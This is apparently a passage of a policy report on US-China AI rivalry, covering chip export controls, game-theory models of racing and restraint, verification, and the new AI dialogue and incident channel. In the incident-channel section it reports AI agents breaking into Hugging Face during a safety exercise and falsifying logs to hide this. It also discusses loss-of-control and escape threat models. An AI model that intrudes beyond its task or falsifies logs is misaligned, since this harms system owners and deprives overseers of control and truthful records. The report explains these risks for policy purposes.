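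Supporters of racing can reply to the charge of lobbying that an argument may be true even if it benefits the people making it. OpenAI's interest in lighter rules is little evidence of what Beijing would do with AGI. They can also say that China's present priorities are a poor guide to its future ones, because its leaders could change their minds in weeks. Since data centres and power stations take years to build, this is a strong reason to build the capacity to race early. It is a weaker reason to race now, because a country could own the largest data centres in the world and still make its companies test each model before training the next.

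### Chip controls since 2022

Restricting China's access to chips also appeals to some people who oppose a race, because a slower rival would leave more time for safety work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has administered most of these restrictions.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
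| October 2023 | Adds the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China, and targets diversion through other countries |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly |
| May 2025 | Drops President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip limits, before it takes effect |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip, with the US taking 25% of the revenue |
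| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres |

The stated purpose of the controls has broadened. BIS described the controls of 2022 and 2023 as limiting China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarises the aims of the December 2024 measures as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

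The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips but still powerful. BusinessToday's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports, citing a House committee's records, that BIS approved sales of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies. More than 30% were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Tencent got all 150,000 chips it sought, but Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000.

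Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At about $27,000 a chip, that would be around 90,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved. Beijing was partly responsible. Nvidia told American regulators in August that the Chinese government had restricted some of the sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

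The arrangement then collapsed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs, including one with a Chinese executive who American officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Five days later his interim replacement said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened. According to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang told members of Congress on 1 December that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of export rules, which he had previously denied.

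### The rule on foreign data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent them in other countries. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The rule of 16 November 2026 reverses that advice for AI chips.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Regulators go by the headquarters of a customer's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. They also count linked data centres as one.

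That threshold would rule out large training runs. Running continuously at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the training threshold in China's draft export rules. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which might be enough to answer customers' questions but would be a poor way to train a large model.

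The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers installed chips if an operator starts renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Companies can apply for an exemption for ordinary recommendation systems, which might let ByteDance keep running a video feed. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies.

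Exporters will also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. Nvidia has reportedly paused orders from data centres in the four Asian countries until it knows how to get licences.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had backed a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests BIS doubted it already had that power. The BIS announcement (2026) also says, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale sees as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

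Beijing objected at once but has acted cautiously. The commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China could cut off rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs, but that would wreck a trade truce whose next deadline is 10 January. Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen two days after the ministry's threat. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Chinese officials blame the new controls on divisions within the administration, and so want to stay close to Trump.

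### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. These figures cover perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reason to hide their machines. They also predate the latest construction by ByteDance and others.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS later approved the sale of more than four times as many American chips to Chinese buyers. Kessler's estimate may have been low, since he had an interest in showing that export controls worked, and Huawei's output has probably grown since.

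Alibaba's request for 950,000 American chips may be the most informative figure, because a company with enough good Chinese chips would be unlikely to ask for that many, especially while its government was urging it to buy Chinese. Alibaba may have inflated the request because it expected to be granted fewer, but even half that number would be more than twice Huawei's estimated chip output for 2025.

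### What the controls do to Chinese incentives

The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies, though by how much is unclear. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet Chinese models have reportedly stayed only months behind American ones, helped by distillation.

A shortage of chips would set China back more if AI did most AI research, because China could run fewer AI researchers. If the assumptions behind the case for racing are right, this is the best argument for export controls on chips, and the small gap between today's American and Chinese models doesn't refute it.

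Huang argues that export controls backfire by making China build its own chip industry. He thinks American sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while a ban protects Huawei from its strongest competitor. Amodei, who like Huang has a commercial interest in the answer, replied in January that China was determined to make its own chips anyway, and that selling it American ones would give it "a big boost" during the many years this would take.

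Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits Amodei's account better. Beijing has limited purchases of the chip even though Washington allows them, so it is unlikely to let Chinese companies become dependent on American chips. It also wanted self-reliance long before the 2022 export controls, and set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. But the controls gave private companies a stronger reason to cooperate. Alibaba and Tencent had preferred Nvidia's chips, and became more willing to buy from Huawei once they could not count on getting Nvidia's.

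Huang's strategy of dependence works only if China cannot make equally good chips, so it needs strict controls on chipmaking equipment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that these controls were crucial to the American lead. Someone could therefore agree with Huang about selling chips and with Rubio about withholding the machines that make them. China has never been able to buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits and come only from the Dutch company ASML.

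The controls might also persuade Chinese leaders that they are in a race. Washington has said it wants to delay China's advanced AI, and since September it has called American chips "super intelligence" technology. A Chinese official who understood the term as researchers use it could conclude that the United States wants to keep superintelligence for itself. Paul Triolo thought in 2025 that Chinese leaders increasingly believed something like this.

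So far, though, Beijing has responded mainly by trying to become self-sufficient in chips. A government that thought superintelligence was close would more likely have bought every H200 it could.

Self-reliance in chips could still make a later race more dangerous, because Washington will lose its main way of slowing China once China can make enough advanced chips of its own. Export controls will matter most if superintelligence arrives within a few years, while China is still short of chips. If it takes 15 years, the controls may have had little effect beyond increasing demand for Huawei's chips.

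Frequent changes in American policy probably make this worse. Within a year Washington allowed sales of the H200, took a share of the revenue, and then restricted the renting of similar chips abroad. A Chinese executive who planned a data centre around American chips in January 2026 would have had to redo the plan by December. For that executive, a slower Huawei chip that is certain to arrive may be the safer choice, even if Washington relaxes its controls again.

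## The case for cooperation and what talks have produced

A race to superintelligence could leave both the United States and China worse off, although Americans who want to race China or deny it chips usually treat a Chinese gain as an American loss. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing exposes the United States to defeat, war and loss of control.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. Even if the United States led, Rendall and colleagues doubt that it could use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. It would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either frighten Beijing into accepting an American safety regime or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

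Besides the danger of a preventive attack, governments that feared falling behind might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, because a machine can react faster than a president. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known in the West as the "dead hand", in case a first strike killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state that was falling further behind might find such a system attractive. Secret hacking also adds to the danger of war, since a government could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military networks.

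A race to build superintelligence carries a danger that earlier arms races did not, the loss of control over the technology itself. Racing leaves less time and money for safety research and makes rivals less willing to do it together. It also lets the least careful developer put everyone at risk. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them went ahead with it.

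Researchers disagree about how likely such a system is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and thought nobody could be very confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues expect that even competitors could cooperate on safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that learned how to keep advanced AI obedient should share the method in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because a method that made AI reliably obedient would also give the Party more dependable police and soldiers, whereas a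 lock on a Soviet warhead made it safer without making it more powerful.

### How fear of losing control changes the choice

The prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing may not describe Beijing's choice, which depends on what China's leaders think would happen if they won the race. Suppose China's payoff is 3 if both countries hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back.

| China's choice | United States holds back | United States races |
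|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, confident of controlling the result | 4 | 1 |
| Race, afraid of losing control | 2 | 1 |

Confident leaders should race whatever the United States does, because racing is worth 4 to them rather than 3 if it holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if it races. Fearful leaders should hold back if they think the chance that the United States will do the same is above one half, and race if it is below. At a 60% chance, restraint is worth 1.8 to them on average and racing 1.6. At 40%, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4.

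If Chinese leaders valued a controlled victory at 4 and counted an escaped system as a loss of 16, because it could end the Party's rule, a 10% chance of escape would lower the expected value of victory to 2. If they feared escape less, they would need more assurance that the United States was holding back. At an expected value of 2.5 they would need a two-thirds chance that it was, and at 3 or more nothing could persuade them to hold back too.

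The title of RAND's 2025 report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, describes the situation of the confident leaders. Rendall and colleagues cite the report on whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Racing alone has a payoff as high as 4 because these leaders believe a winner could. If leaders doubted this, or doubted that they could control what they had built, mutual restraint could last because neither side would want to be the first to break it.

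The terms of an agreement could still make it unattractive to China. The example assumes that China values mutual restraint as much as the United States does, but a freeze would keep the trailing country behind. If Chinese leaders therefore valued a freeze at only 2, racing would never be worse than holding back, even for fearful leaders. A shared limit on AI capabilities would probably appeal to them more, because China could still advance to that limit.

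### What inspectors could check

Verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping its word, could change China's decision about whether to race even if inspections are poor. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 40% chance that the United States is holding back, so they lean towards racing. Inspectors then look for a secret American project, which they would find half the time if it existed. In 100 such cases, the 40 in which the United States was holding back would all produce a clean report, and so would 30 of the other 60. After a clean report, the chance that the United States was holding back would be 40 out of 70, or 57%.

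Inspections also make cheating less attractive. A country that raced in secret would get 4 if nobody noticed, but if inspectors caught it early, the other country would race too and both would get 1. If the chance of being caught were above one third, cheating on a partner that was holding back would be worth less on average than the 3 each country gets when both hold back. Good enough inspections could therefore make an agreement worth keeping even for leaders with no fear of losing control.

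Large training runs are the easiest AI activity to inspect because they need tens of thousands of chips in a few places and as much electricity as a town. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and inspectors could compare the number of chips with sales records. To learn what the chips were doing, inspectors would need to get inside, and both governments would suspect them of spying. Chinese officials would also worry that an American inspector could reveal the locations of their best chips to people planning sabotage.

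Rendall and colleagues point out that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so checks based on chips would get weaker each year. A Chinese company may rent about 750 chips in one place without an American licence, and those chips would now need more than ten years to complete a very large training run. If software improvements cut the required calculations to a third every year, close to the rate Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024, the same chips could do an equivalent run in about 16 days five years from now. An agreement on chips might gain several years, and its negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

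Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could also monitor arms control agreements, though each government would have to trust the system. They are more hopeful about joint safety research than about restrictions, and see bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums as an important first step.

The most ambitious idea is to put advanced AI research under a single international body. The United States proposed something like this for atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. It wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and neither gave way. Any plan to pool AI research would raise the same dispute over whether the leading country should give up its lead before or after its rival opened its laboratories.

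### Whether Beijing would keep its word

China's record on agreements is mixed. In September 2015 Xi promised President Barack Obama that China would not hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Security companies saw fewer intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. That agreement had no inspectors, but China has accepted them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they regularly visit its chemical plants.

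Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison with superintelligence, and Beijing has been much less open about them. It has never let American inspectors examine its nuclear forces, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Secrecy helps a country with the smaller arsenal because an enemy cannot target weapons it cannot find. A country with fewer chips could favor secrecy for the same reason.

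Beijing might also break an agreement unintentionally if a company hid a project or the company's home city protected it. To comply, the Party would therefore have to learn far more about what its own laboratories were doing than its rules on chatbots now require.

Sincerity is harder to judge, because Beijing gives up nothing by issuing public warnings. Whether or not it is afraid, talking about AI safety supports its campaign for a larger role in writing global rules, and may encourage Americans who want their own companies to slow down. But the warnings in *Qiushi* and the papers from the Party School are written for Chinese officials, so they are unlikely to be meant to mislead foreigners. This is the best evidence that some of the concern is real.

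Actions that required Beijing to give something up would be better evidence. It could license large training runs, inspect models that companies keep to themselves, or tell Washington when a Chinese system escaped from a test. It has not publicly taken any of these steps. A government that cared mainly about growth and censorship would behave in much the same way.

### Whether Washington would

Chinese leaders have their own reasons to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. An agreement on superintelligence might have to last for decades, but Trump leaves office in January 2029.

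Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks this has reduced Trump's ability to keep his promises to Xi. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit says Beijing still sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. If Lee is right, Beijing has reason to get what it can from Trump soon, and also to doubt that any of it will last.

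American officials have at least addressed the Party's greatest fear. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was pursuing neither the "strangulation" of China nor regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the region, and his assurance cannot bind a later president.

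### The talks before Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes this agreement as a forerunner of the present talks. The promise required little of either side, since neither had said it wanted to hand the decision to a machine, and neither offered a way to verify compliance.

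Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two meetings together produced agreements on trade, investment and better communication about AI risks.

Officials held the first session of the new AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, a commerce ministry spokesman confirmed on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two sides had held talks in Geneva two years earlier, but this was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the session, and that the two sides discussed the risks and public benefits of AI.

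He and Bessent also negotiate tariffs, which gives the AI talks a regular timetable and access to both leaders. But it also ties the AI talks to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily end too.

The two governments described the results of the Washington summit differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November" and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council described a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the term does not appear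 in the Chinese text. The American name means only that the talks concern AI.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two weeks later, in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Abiri proposed much the same subject, what developers must do before they release a system. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the second session, but it is unclear whether the officials met that day.

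### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

Bessent described the agreement loosely. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "no major military operation". A rule about any decision would cover a drone that picks its own target, while a rule about major operations might let drones pick their own targets once a general had approved an invasion.

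No written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Foreign Ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. It did not mention limits on military systems, as volny.centrum.cz points out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

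Reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI remain unconfirmed. In the closest public statement, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, but he did not describe any. At the same press conference he announced that he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, and admitted he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers. In its account, China promises more cooperation on AI but names no guardrails.

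| Occasion | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November, on military AI | Humans must be involved in major military operations | AI must stay under human control; no military limits named |
| Shenzhen, November, on safety rules | Some common safety mechanisms, not described | More cooperation on AI |

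Trump's other remarks make common rules look unlikely. Although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations, VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In September he had also ruled out sharing American progress, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News.

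### What the incident channel would need

The AI incident channel is the most concrete result so far, although the US and Chinese governments have not said what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or networks in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other, and they would need technical staff to do it.

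Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the talks to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

The July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face shows why a channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. If similar agents had entered a Chinese military network, Chinese officers might well have taken the intrusion for an American attack. A prompt call from Washington could have helped if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion, the government had learned of it and Beijing had believed the explanation. The last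 condition is the hardest to meet, because a government that really was attacking would give the same explanation.

China has also cut off contact when angry. It suspended several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and restored high-level military talks only in late 2023. Triolo thinks the AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes September's modest results may be close to the most that relations now allow. In his view, China is close enough to the United States to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

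### Beijing's position on a slowdown

Calls for stricter AI rules and a slowdown grew louder in the United States in September, and Trump played them down. Beijing does not seem to have answered them directly. On 28 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the United Nations should be central to AI governance and said China was ready to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua. He neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown.

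China's leaders prefer to talk about who writes the rules for AI. In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials want to base in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has rejected regulation of AI by international bodies. When it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November, a Chinese government spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to China News Service. China had proposed export licences for its own most advanced models the month before.

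China has reason to stay silent on a slowdown because it is behind. It would gain time without promising anything if American companies slowed down by themselves, whereas joining them would mean accepting limits while it was still short of chips, and perhaps letting inspectors in. Beijing has no obvious reason to make the first offer, particularly when Trump refuses to slow down.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but neither side has announced an AI agreement for the meeting. After the September summit, Beijing revealed that the two countries' armed forces were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The Korea Times reports that progress has been slow because American officials disagree about the memorandum. Military working groups still met in Washington and Shanghai in November. The Shanghai meeting, on unsafe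 encounters at sea and in the air, opened two days after the new chip controls.
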